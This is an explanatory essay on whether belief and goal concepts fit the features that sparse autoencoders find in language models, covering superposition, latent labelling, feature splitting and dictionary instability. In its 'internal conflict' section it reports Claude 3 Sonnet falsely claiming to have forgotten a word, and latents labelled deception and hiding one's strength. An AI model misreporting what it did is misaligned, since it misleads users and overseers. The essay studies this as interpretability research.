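# Folk-psychological concepts and the features language models learn

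## What are belief and goal concepts, and what are the features of a language model?

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions. People apply it to one another without noticing, and they now apply it to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. These models take in text and compute a probability for every possible next piece of it. A user might say that a chatbot thinks the shop is open, or that it wants to please. Engineers can inspect a model more fully than anyone can inspect a person, because they can record every number it computes. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. One of its main tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks them down into thousands or millions of units. Researchers then label the units with ordinary words, including mental ones such as "deception"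 or "internal conflict", but the labels often fit badly. Whether this is a reason against describing models in terms of beliefs and goals depends on what those concepts are and how the units arise.

### Belief, desire and intention

Suppose Marta leaves a meeting at ten to three and walks down to the street. A colleague explains that she believes her parking runs out at three and wants to avoid a fine. Her belief is about how things are, and it is mistaken if the meter runs until four. Her desire is about how things should turn out, and if she is fined, the desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken. She leaves because she has both. If she had wanted to avoid a fine but believed the meter ran until five, she would have stayed. She forms an intention when she settles on a plan. At two o'clock she may want both to hear the whole meeting and to save her money, but once she intends to leave at ten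 to three, she sets an alarm and turns down a coffee that would delay her.

Philosophers call beliefs and goals propositional attitudes, meaning mental states that take a stance on a proposition, which is roughly what a "that" clause expresses. People can hold different attitudes to the same proposition. Marta believes that her parking runs out at three, her passenger fears that it does, and a driver waiting for the space may hope that it does. The difference between attitudes can matter a great deal. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that believing that a house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire.

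The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, revised November 2025) lists what a person needs to read minds in this way: a grasp of the attitudes, a grasp of their contents, and some sense of how the attitudes work together. On an influential view that the entry traces to the philosopher David Lewis, this last item gives mental words their meaning. "Belief" means whatever state is produced by perception and testimony, combines with desires to yield action, and supports further beliefs. So carrying information about a parking meter is not enough to make a state a belief. A thermometer carries information about the temperature, but few people would say that it believes anything.

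Philosophers disagree about how much this practice commits its users to. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a heavy-duty reading, the colleague's explanation is true only if there are states inside Marta, with those contents, that cause her to walk out. A light-duty reading requires less. The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which belief talk is a quick way of predicting many kinds of system, and beliefs are about as real as centres of gravity, which help an engineer to calculate but are not physical parts of a bridge. A failed search for beliefs inside a language model would therefore count against belief talk on the heavy-duty reading, but might not on a light-duty one.

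Belief and desire do not cover all human behaviour either. The same entry reports that Peter Carruthers argues in a 2025 book that the standard belief–desire model deals poorly with habits, fast skilled performance and much of what people do out of emotion. An imperfect fit between this scheme and a language model may therefore not distinguish the language model from people.

### Activations, directions and superposition

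A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer it computes a list of numbers for that token, often thousands of them, called the activation. One can picture the activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The numbers are unlabeled, so researchers must first find out which aspects of the arrow represent which properties of the text.

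Most work on this task rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, split it into two claims. Decomposability means that an activation divides into parts that one can understand independently. Linearity means that each part corresponds to a direction. If a model represents properties 1, 2 and so on with directions W₁, W₂ and so on, and a text has these properties to degrees x₁, x₂ and so on, then the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … The classic illustration uses lists of numbers that stand for single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", as if one fixed direction carried gender and another royalty. Elhage and colleagues also give a reason to expect properties to lie along directions. Most of a network's computation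 is multiplication and addition, so a later layer can pick out such a property in one step.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Two language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and others place numbers along a spiral. The weak version has plenty of support, for properties ranging from sentiment to latitude and longitude, but evidence for one property in one model does not carry over to other properties or models. Even word arithmetic is less reliable than its reputation suggests. One well-known set of word representations solved 75 percent of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30 percent in a larger one. Lee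 and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation has a definite meaning only relative to a particular model, layer, definition of the property and set of test texts. Methods that look for directions can therefore find many features, but may not find all of them.

A space of d dimensions has only d directions at right angles to one another, but a model trained on a large part of the internet can use far more than d properties. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent the extra properties by using directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one property makes some others look faintly present too, an effect called interference. Interference stays low as long as properties are sparse, meaning that each is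 absent from most texts, because then few of them occur on the same token.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in toy networks trained on artificial data. They trained a network to store five properties of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, meaning each property was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks, but the basic arithmetic does. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that where features far outnumber neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out a separate neuron for each.

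A neuron is a single position on the list of numbers, at a point where the network's design gives individual positions some significance. Superposition explains why neurons make poor units of meaning. Anthropic's research summary *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older vision model, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, polysemanticity need not be a defect of training, because the network's architecture fixes the neurons' axes, while training determines the feature directions, and nothing forces the two to line up.

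### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the meaningful directions are not the axes, researchers need another way to find them. One way is to train a small second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the language model's activations. The SAE learns to rebuild each activation from a few active units out of a large set. The set is called the dictionary, and each unit is called a latent.

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes one number for each latent: it multiplies x by a list of weights, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. A latent whose number stays above zero is active, or fires. The decoder then works in the opposite direction. Each latent has a decoder direction d, an arrow in the same space as x, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activity f and adds up the results:

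x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation and b is a constant arrow. Training adjusts all the weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, the loss for one token is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the total activity of the latents. The researcher sets the number λ, which determines how much accuracy to give up for a sparser description. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k most active latents on each token (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*).

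A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and a dictionary has three latents, which respond to weather, music and law. Their decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), each of length 1. On some token the model computes the activation (3, 0.5). The encoder uses the same three directions as weights, so it gets 3 for weather, 0.5 for music, and −0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −2.2 for law. It then subtracts 0.5 from each result and sets negative values to zero, which leaves weather at 2.5 and the other two at zero. The decoder returns 2.5 × (1, 0) = (2.5, 0). Each number is off by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With λ at 1, the loss is 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.0.

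Without the subtraction, weather would be 3 and music 0.5. The decoder would rebuild (3, 0.5) exactly, and the loss would be 0 + 3.5 = 3.5, compared with 3 for the sparse description. Training with λ = 1 therefore favors "weather" over "weather with a little music", even though the second description is more accurate. With λ = 0.1, training favors the exact description, whose loss is 0.35, over the sparse one, whose loss is 0.75. Whether music appears in the description therefore depends on the researcher's choice of λ, not on any fact about the model. The penalty also reduces the weather latent from its true value of 3 to 2.5. Templeton and colleagues call this effect shrinkage, because the penalty makes an SAE underestimate how strongly its latents are present.

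The same example contains a polysemantic neuron. A token about law might have the activation (−3, −4), so the first number is large in magnitude for both weather and law, and nobody could interpret it alone. The law latent is active on this token but not on the earlier one. Dictionary size also matters. With λ at 0.1, a fourth latent pointing along (3, 0.5) would reconstruct that activation at a loss of about 0.30, lower than any combination above, so training a larger dictionary favors giving frequent mixtures their own latents. Feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one as the dictionary grows, arises from such pressures.

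Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three of them, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the true ones. In the largest dictionary, about 65 percent of the latents never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. The latents that did fire were far easier to interpret than neurons, and they did not simply duplicate neurons. For 82 percent of the latents in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. The team could not tell whether a dictionary was right, because nobody had a list of true features to check it against. They used the loss, which rewards accuracy and sparsity,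 as a stand-in for what they wanted, an understandable account of the model.

### A latent is not yet a feature

A feature is a property that the model itself represents, whether or not any method has found it, and a latent is a unit of a dictionary that researchers have trained. Much of the literature calls both "features". The 34 million features that Templeton and colleagues describe are latents, so the number is a count of units in the dictionary, not of features in the model. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) contrasts latents with neurons. A neuron is part of the model, while a latent is a learned approximation to something in it. Odd behavior in a neuron is therefore odd behavior in the model, but odd behavior in a latent may come from the model, the dictionary or the match between them.

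The distinction is hard to apply because researchers don't agree on what features are. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and were wary of settling on any. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because it includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand. This is too narrow, since a network that predicts how proteins fold might depend on a chemical structure no chemist has noticed. They leaned toward the third, which defines a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. This definition rightly leaves open whether features match human words, because requiring a match would decide by definition whether belief and goal words describe models.

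Philosophers of mind distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal item that does the representing, from its content, which is what the item represents. Williams and colleagues note that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, such as a direction in activation space and the bridge in San Francisco that it represents. A dictionary provides only candidate vehicles, so researchers have to determine their contents by other means.

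The content of a latent is also likely to differ in kind from that of a belief. A latent might represent a thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, or a kind of text, such as Korean text. A belief is an attitude towards a whole proposition, such as that the bridge is closed today. A latent that fires on mentions of rain would fire alike on "it is raining", "I hope it rains" and "it never rains here", so a researcher could not tell from its activity alone whether the model treats rain as a fact, a hope or a fiction. Williams and colleagues think that few people have investigated two important questions: how models build propositions out of smaller parts, and whether they distinguish something like believing from something like intending.

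### How latents get their names

A newly trained latent is identified only by a number. To label it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, and look for what they share. With millions of latents, they use another language model to do the labelling. In the usual procedure, as Peng and colleagues describe it, the labelling model receives some texts on which the latent is highly active and some on which it is not, and writes a short description of the difference. A language model then marks whether new texts contain the described concept, and the label is scored by how well those marks agree with the latent's actual activity.

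Templeton and colleagues tested a few latents more thoroughly than most are tested before being named. One fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a short Python program. It also fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it did not detect misspellings in general. Because it fired on division by zero and invalid inputs too, they labelled it "code error" rather than something specific to misspellings in code. They then set the latent to a high value while the model read a correct program, and the model produced an error message that the program would not have caused. Adding to a model's activations in this way is called steering, and it tests whether a direction affects behaviour as its label suggests.

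The usual procedure of reading the texts on which a latent fires can show what information retrieval calls precision, but not recall. For a latent labelled "rain", precision is the share of its firings that occur on texts about rain, and recall is the share of all texts about rain on which it fires. If it fires on 50 texts, 48 of them about rain, and the collection holds 200 texts about rain, its precision is 96 percent and its recall is 24 percent. A researcher who reads only those 50 texts will find the label excellent, because they do not include the 152 texts about rain that the latent missed.

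An early example appears in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that introduced the method for language models. One of its latents fires almost only on apostrophes, so "apostrophe" is a good label for what it responds to. But this latent misses many apostrophes, and two others respond to apostrophes in particular settings, such as those in "we'll" and "don't", so the first latent does not account for everything that responds to apostrophes.

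Templeton and colleagues had the same difficulty with Claude 3 Sonnet. To measure precision, they asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about a thousand firings of each of four latents on a scale from 0, for irrelevant text, to 3, for a clean match with the label. Strong firings scored high, but weak ones matched the label less closely. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They found no comparable way to measure recall on a large scale, because that requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept. They did check that the bridge latent fired on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. This is reassuring for a famous landmark, but texts about abstract concepts, including mental ones, are harder to sample.

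Tian and colleagues later got around this difficulty by giving a language model the passages on which a latent fires, asking it for new passages of the same kind, and counting how often the latent fired on those. Of 1,347 latents whose labels had scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. By this measure, poor recall affects only a minority of well-labelled latents, but a good label score does not rule it out. The test left out rare latents and those that depend on long stretches of context.

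The technical literature uses precision and recall the other way round. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) treats the written explanation as the detector and the latent's firing as the thing to detect. An explanation that is too broad then has good recall but poor precision, because it covers every firing and much else. This is the same mismatch as the blind spot in the rain example, where the latent fires too rarely for its label.

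There are two further reasons to doubt labels. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an argument for stricter causal reasoning in the field, point out that a label's success at predicting when a latent fires is evidence only of a correlation, and that automated scores can be high even for random structure. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, question the assumption that every latent has a meaning to find. They examined the weights of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models and found that, on average across the layers, about a quarter of latents push the model toward a coherent group of output words. The exact share depends on the thresholds they chose, and a latent that fails this test may still have a meaning that a few words can't capture. But some latents may mainly affect which earlier words the model draws on, and a labelling model that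 has to write a description will write one for those too.

### A latent called "internal conflict"

Researchers first labelled latents with mental words in their work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model is now several generations old, but the work matters historically because it set the pattern for much that followed. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a word and asked it to forget the word. A model of this type cannot forget a word that is still in the text it is processing, but Sonnet normally replied that it had. Just before that reply, a latent labelled "internal conflicts and dilemmas" was active. The label came from the latent's top passages, which were about people in a quandary. When the researchers set this latent to twice its usual maximum, Sonnet repeated the word and explained that it could not forget it. Raising a different latent, labelled "openness and honesty", also produced a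 truthful answer.

The steering results show that both directions influence whether the reply is true, which the labels alone could not show, but they don't establish that Sonnet was torn about lying and then came clean. The conflict label came from passages about people, in a collection of text that contained no conversations in the chat format Sonnet was trained to use. It is a guess that the latent represents the same thing in a chat, and a much bolder guess that it represents a conflict within Sonnet. It might instead indicate that the situation is the kind in which a person would feel torn. The two latents also had similar effects despite their different labels, which weakens the case for reading either label literally.

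Templeton and colleagues also found latents for deception, manipulation and hiding one's strength, but they warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A model trained on many stories of betrayal needs some representation of betrayal to follow their plots. The researchers add that a model may use its representations of emotion to tell a user that it has no emotions.

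A model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. On the standard philosophical definition, which Williams and colleagues set out, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to form a false belief. Lying requires an assertion that the speaker does not believe. A novelist whose character says something untrue is neither lying nor deceiving, and someone who gives wrong directions by mistake is not deceiving because the error is unintentional. Sonnet's claim to have forgotten could easily give a user a false belief, but it was deception only if something in Sonnet played the role of an intention. Finding a latent that fires on texts about dilemmas, or even on texts about deceit, does not establish whether anything did.

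### Carving at the joints

Plato compared good classification to good butchery, which cuts an animal at its joints. The phrase "carving nature at its joints" has since stood for the idea that some categories follow real divisions and others do not. "Jade" is a familiar example of a category that does not. Jewellers used the word for centuries for what turned out to be two different minerals. It works well enough in a shop, but a chemist who predicted the behaviour of one piece from that of another would often be wrong.

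Researchers studying one small language model first looked for the wrong distinction in its activations. The model was trained only on records of games of Othello, a board game with black and white discs. As Lee and colleagues recount, researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a chosen property off the activations, to tell whether a square held a black or a white disc. The probes were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time. When the probes instead had to tell the discs of the player to move from those of the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 percent in the fourth layer. The model represented the board in terms of "mine" and "yours". Describing the discs as black and white is natural and accurate in every game, but relying on that description alone could have led researchers to conclude that the model had no simple representation of the board.

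Williams and colleagues doubt that a neural network has exactly one correct set of parts, although interpretability researchers often speak of carving networks at their joints as if it did. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and none of these is the one correct level for dividing up living things. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a division of a network by how well it supports explanation, prediction and control for the purpose at hand, and different purposes may favour different divisions. Joshi and colleagues reach a related conclusion from statistics. An SAE finds one sparse way to reconstruct activations, but the procedure does not prove that it is the only one. Evidence narrows the candidates to a group that the available tests cannot tell apart, though a further test might.

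Even so, facts about a network constrain the choice of categories. The gap between 75 and 99 percent in the Othello model, for example, does not depend on a researcher's purposes. A pluralist can accept several good ways of dividing up a network and still reject a bad one, so it remains a real question whether "belief" and "goal" are among the good ones.

If a dictionary's latents don't line up with words like "belief" and "goal", one possible explanation is that these concepts are wrong for models. Belief and goal would then be like black and white in the Othello model, a division that is natural to human observers but that the network does not use. Eliminativists make a similar claim about people, arguing that beliefs and desires as ordinarily conceived do not exist. The other explanation is that the method is imperfect. The latent for apostrophes misses many apostrophes, but we don't conclude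 that the concept of an apostrophe is confused or that the model can't tell apostrophes from commas. If latents fit even punctuation loosely, a loose fit with "deception" or "intention" is weak evidence against those concepts in particular.

Both explanations may be true, since researchers could be using imprecise methods to study something that folk-psychological concepts also describe badly. Neither may be true, either. A traffic jam is real, and drivers plan around it, but a mechanic who took apart every car in it would find no component to label "jam". Similarly, on a light-duty reading of folk psychology, the concepts of belief and goal could correctly describe what a model does over a whole conversation without appearing in an accurate list of its parts.

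## What happens to features when the dictionary grows?

Researchers choose how many latents a dictionary will have before they train it, although nobody knows how many features the model has. A larger dictionary often replaces a broad latent from a smaller one with several narrower latents, which is called feature splitting. A word that labels the broad latent may then match no latent in the larger dictionary. If dictionaries listed a model's real parts, a larger one should keep all the latents of a smaller one and add the missing ones.

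### One latent becomes three

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first reported the effect in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which studied a one-layer language model. Their smallest dictionary had 512 latents, and one of these fired on base64, a code that writes arbitrary data, such as an email attachment, as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, three fired on base64. One fired mainly on letters within it and another mainly on digits. The third fired on base64 that encodes ordinary text, which the researchers worked out after noticing its strong response to "ICAgICAg", the code for six spaces. A dictionary of 16,384 latents had many more for base64.

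The new latents matched differences in what the model predicts. The model's tokens group neighbouring digits together, so a digit token is normally followed by a non-digit, and the digit latent makes digits much less likely to come next. Similarly, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose makes "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next, while a narrower latent in the larger dictionary, for "the" in texts on machine learning, does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". Few people would have thought to ask whether a small language model distinguishes between kinds of base64.

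Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features", which an SAE would return if its dictionary had no size limit. In this picture, many of the features have similar directions, and a small dictionary covers each group of similar features with one latent. A small dictionary would then be a summary of a large one, and choosing the wrong size would do little harm. Their own data did not fit this picture perfectly, because latents merged as well as split from one size to the next.

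Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique (the same for everyone), complete (nothing is left out) and atomic (no feature can be broken down further). In chemistry, the list of elements meets all three conditions. Splitting shows that the latents of small dictionaries are not atomic. Larger dictionaries than anyone has yet trained might contain atomic latents, but Leask and colleagues argue that enlarging a dictionary can also make its latents less atomic.

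### Why one active latent beats two

They illustrate the argument with an imaginary network that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square activates only one. The six latents are simpler units, but training rewards the sparser description that the nine provide.

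A simple example shows how much a combined latent can reduce the loss. Suppose that "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and that a blue square's activation is their sum. Both dictionaries can rebuild it exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. The smaller dictionary uses two latents with an activity of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. The larger one uses a single "blue square" latent, whose direction has length 1 and points midway between the other two. This latent needs an activity of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The larger dictionary's penalty is almost a third lower, although it contains no new information about colour or shape and has no latent that fires on everything blue. Its latents for blue things still have related directions. Researchers usually compare directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical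 directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine between "blue square" and "blue circle" is 0.5, because "blue" makes up half of each.

A larger dictionary can split features even when the data contain no finer ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data that form two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. Only two features generated the data, membership of one cloud and membership of the other. Yet a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, for every value of λ up to about 7. Makelov and colleagues also found a less artificial case in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. In the task they studied, a name could be in one of two positions in a sentence, but this feature was spread over at least ten latents.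 The researchers could see no shared meaning in the prompts on which each latent fired. So when a latent splits in a larger dictionary, the new latents may reflect distinctions that the model represents, as with base64, or they may only lower the loss.

The theoretical paper *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries (2026)* derives splitting from the training objective for features that form a hierarchy. In such a hierarchy, a lower-level feature such as "dog" occurs only with a higher-level one such as "animal". The dictionary that does best on the objective may have a latent for each lower-level category and none for the higher one. Most everyday concepts belong to a hierarchy like this, including mental ones such as lying and bluffing, which are both kinds of deception.

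### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving latents from one dictionary to another, which they call stitching. They trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the size each time from 768 latents to 98,304. Since a rebuilt activation is a sum of the latents' terms, a researcher can add a term from a larger dictionary to a smaller one's sum and measure the error again. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the sum now includes it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it can replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

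Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. This cutoff predicted the effect on the error fairly well. The dictionary of 1,536 latents had 657 that were novel compared with the dictionary of 768. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary had no similar latent. Both dictionaries reconstructed tokens with this phrase less accurately than other tokens, but the smaller one's error rose twice as much. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 percent. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete as well as coarse. The largest was probably incomplete too, since the last doubling still reduced the error from 1.21 to 1.14.

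Some reconstruction latents had split off from a broader latent. Others resembled several latents of the smaller dictionary, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". To test whether such latents could be broken down into simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 dictionaries instead of on activations. It reconstructed each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The meta-SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and a latent for rugby into meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R.

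These decompositions look sensible. To check that they had not just picked good examples, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20 percent. The test was not hard, because the four wrong answers were random latents, and "sport" and "Ireland" are enough to identify a rugby latent when the alternatives are unrelated to either. There is stronger evidence in the close resemblance between the meta-latents and the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with their nearest counterparts from such a dictionary, accuracy dropped only a little. Latents in large dictionaries therefore seem to be partly made of latents from small ones.

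The meta-SAE accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the decoder directions, so whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous scientists with an interest in electricity may lie in the remaining 45 percent. Shi and colleagues add that the meta-SAE takes apart the dictionary's weights, and that nobody checked whether the pieces correspond to anything the model does when it processes a text about Einstein. The experiment shows that the latent can be broken down, and so is not atomic, but it does not show that the model combines the concepts of Germany and electricity to represent Einstein. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied two fairly small language models, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task.

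### The same data and a different seed

Even two dictionaries of the same size can learn different features. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. An algorithm then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize the pairs' overall similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner when the algorithm compared encoder weights as when it compared decoder weights, and if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both cases.

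Two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents trained on Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42 percent of their latents. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, shared 30 percent. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew, though it would be expected to rise if larger dictionaries were converging on a single true list. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia, and about 35 percent of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1, but the latent paired with it in the other dictionary fired on stray characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of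 a model's activations and not a list of the features the model truly uses.

Leask and colleagues had also compared two dictionaries of the same size, and found matches for 94 percent of latents. Much of the gap comes from the type of SAE. Leask and colleagues used a small dictionary trained with a sparsity penalty, while Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK, which fixes the number of active latents, and found more overlap when they switched to the penalty. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the tradeoff between stability and variation explained on GPT-2, with about 62 latents active per token. A dictionary trained with the penalty had almost no unstable latents, meaning latents that reappear in at most 5 percent of other runs. But it explained 83 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 percent for a TopK dictionary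 of similar sparsity, in which about 10 percent of latents were unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries with different seeds, enough to estimate how often each latent reappears. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs. Removing a group of these stable latents harmed the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the automatic labels for unstable latents, compared with 11 percent for stable latents, whose labels more often described phrases and broader meanings. A latent for a concept like deception is therefore more likely to be stable than one for a fragment of spelling, although the Supreme Court latent is a reason not to rely on this in any particular case.

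Taken together, the unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differed, so they were not pure noise. Similarly, two surveyors can record the same positions using different directions, one measuring north and east and the other measuring along two streets that run at an angle to the compass. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Where a model's features are crowded together like this, the model may determine the region while the random seed determines which latents the dictionary finds there. The artificial data show that this can happen, but they don't show that it accounts for every unstable latent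 in a real model.

Insufficient training explains part of the disagreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for a small Google model with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents with a close match in the reference rose from 2 percent with 5 million training tokens to 29 percent with 50 million. Both dictionaries already rebuilt activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents have settled. But more training helps only up to a point. In the main setting of Gerasimov and colleagues, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

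### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, challenge the conventional view by 2025 that latents are unstable and become ever narrower as dictionaries grow. They start by assuming that atoms exist, meaning that the model's representation of any text is exactly a sum, in varying amounts, of at most K directions from a long list of M. The directions must also be distinct enough that one can work out from the sum which ones went into it.

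Their first theorem is that, if the texts are varied enough, any dictionary of the same length that describes every text exactly, with the same limit on active units, is this list in a different order. Under the same condition, no dictionary can describe every text exactly with a lower limit. A shorter dictionary can describe them all exactly only if it uses at least twice as many active units on some texts.

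The nine combined latents describe every coloured shape with one active unit where the six simple ones need two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the coloured shapes are not "varied enough" in its sense. The theorem requires every set of K atoms to occur together somewhere, but nothing in the example is both red and blue. It also requires the amounts to vary freely. If a shape could be strongly blue and only faintly square, with amounts of 1 and 0.2, a single "blue square" latent could at best give 0.6 for both, while the simple latents would still be exact. Whether the atoms are unique therefore depends on how freely concepts combine in the texts. Peng and colleagues supply computer-checked proofs, so any doubt is about whether the assumptions hold.

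Real dictionaries are much smaller than M and rebuild activations only approximately. A second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case under somewhat different conditions, including that no atom's presence guarantees another's. Under these conditions, a dictionary of m latents, trained with the right sparsity, recovers the most common atoms, specifically every atom whose frequency exceeds a fixed multiple of the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of atoms sure to be recovered grows only with the square root of m, so a dictionary has to be four times as large to guarantee twice as many. In simulations, the dictionaries did much better than this. A third theorem extends the result to hierarchies, where a child such as "dog" never occurs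 without its parent "pet".

From these theorems they derive three predictions:

- Many latents in a small dictionary should have a match in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different collections of text should share the latents for concepts that are common in both.
- Sufficiently large dictionaries should contain both broad parent concepts and their narrower children, even if the parents went missing at a medium size.

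Peng and colleagues explain the last and most surprising prediction by the number of latents that training allots to a family of concepts. Suppose that "pet", "dog" and "cat" are all atoms. If training allots one latent to this family, the best choice is a latent that fires on all pets. If it allots two, the best choice is a pair of mixtures, "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", which they call molecules. No latent then fires on all pets. With three, the dictionary can have "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. A researcher who stopped at the medium size would conclude that the general concept had been replaced by special cases, although both molecules still contained it.

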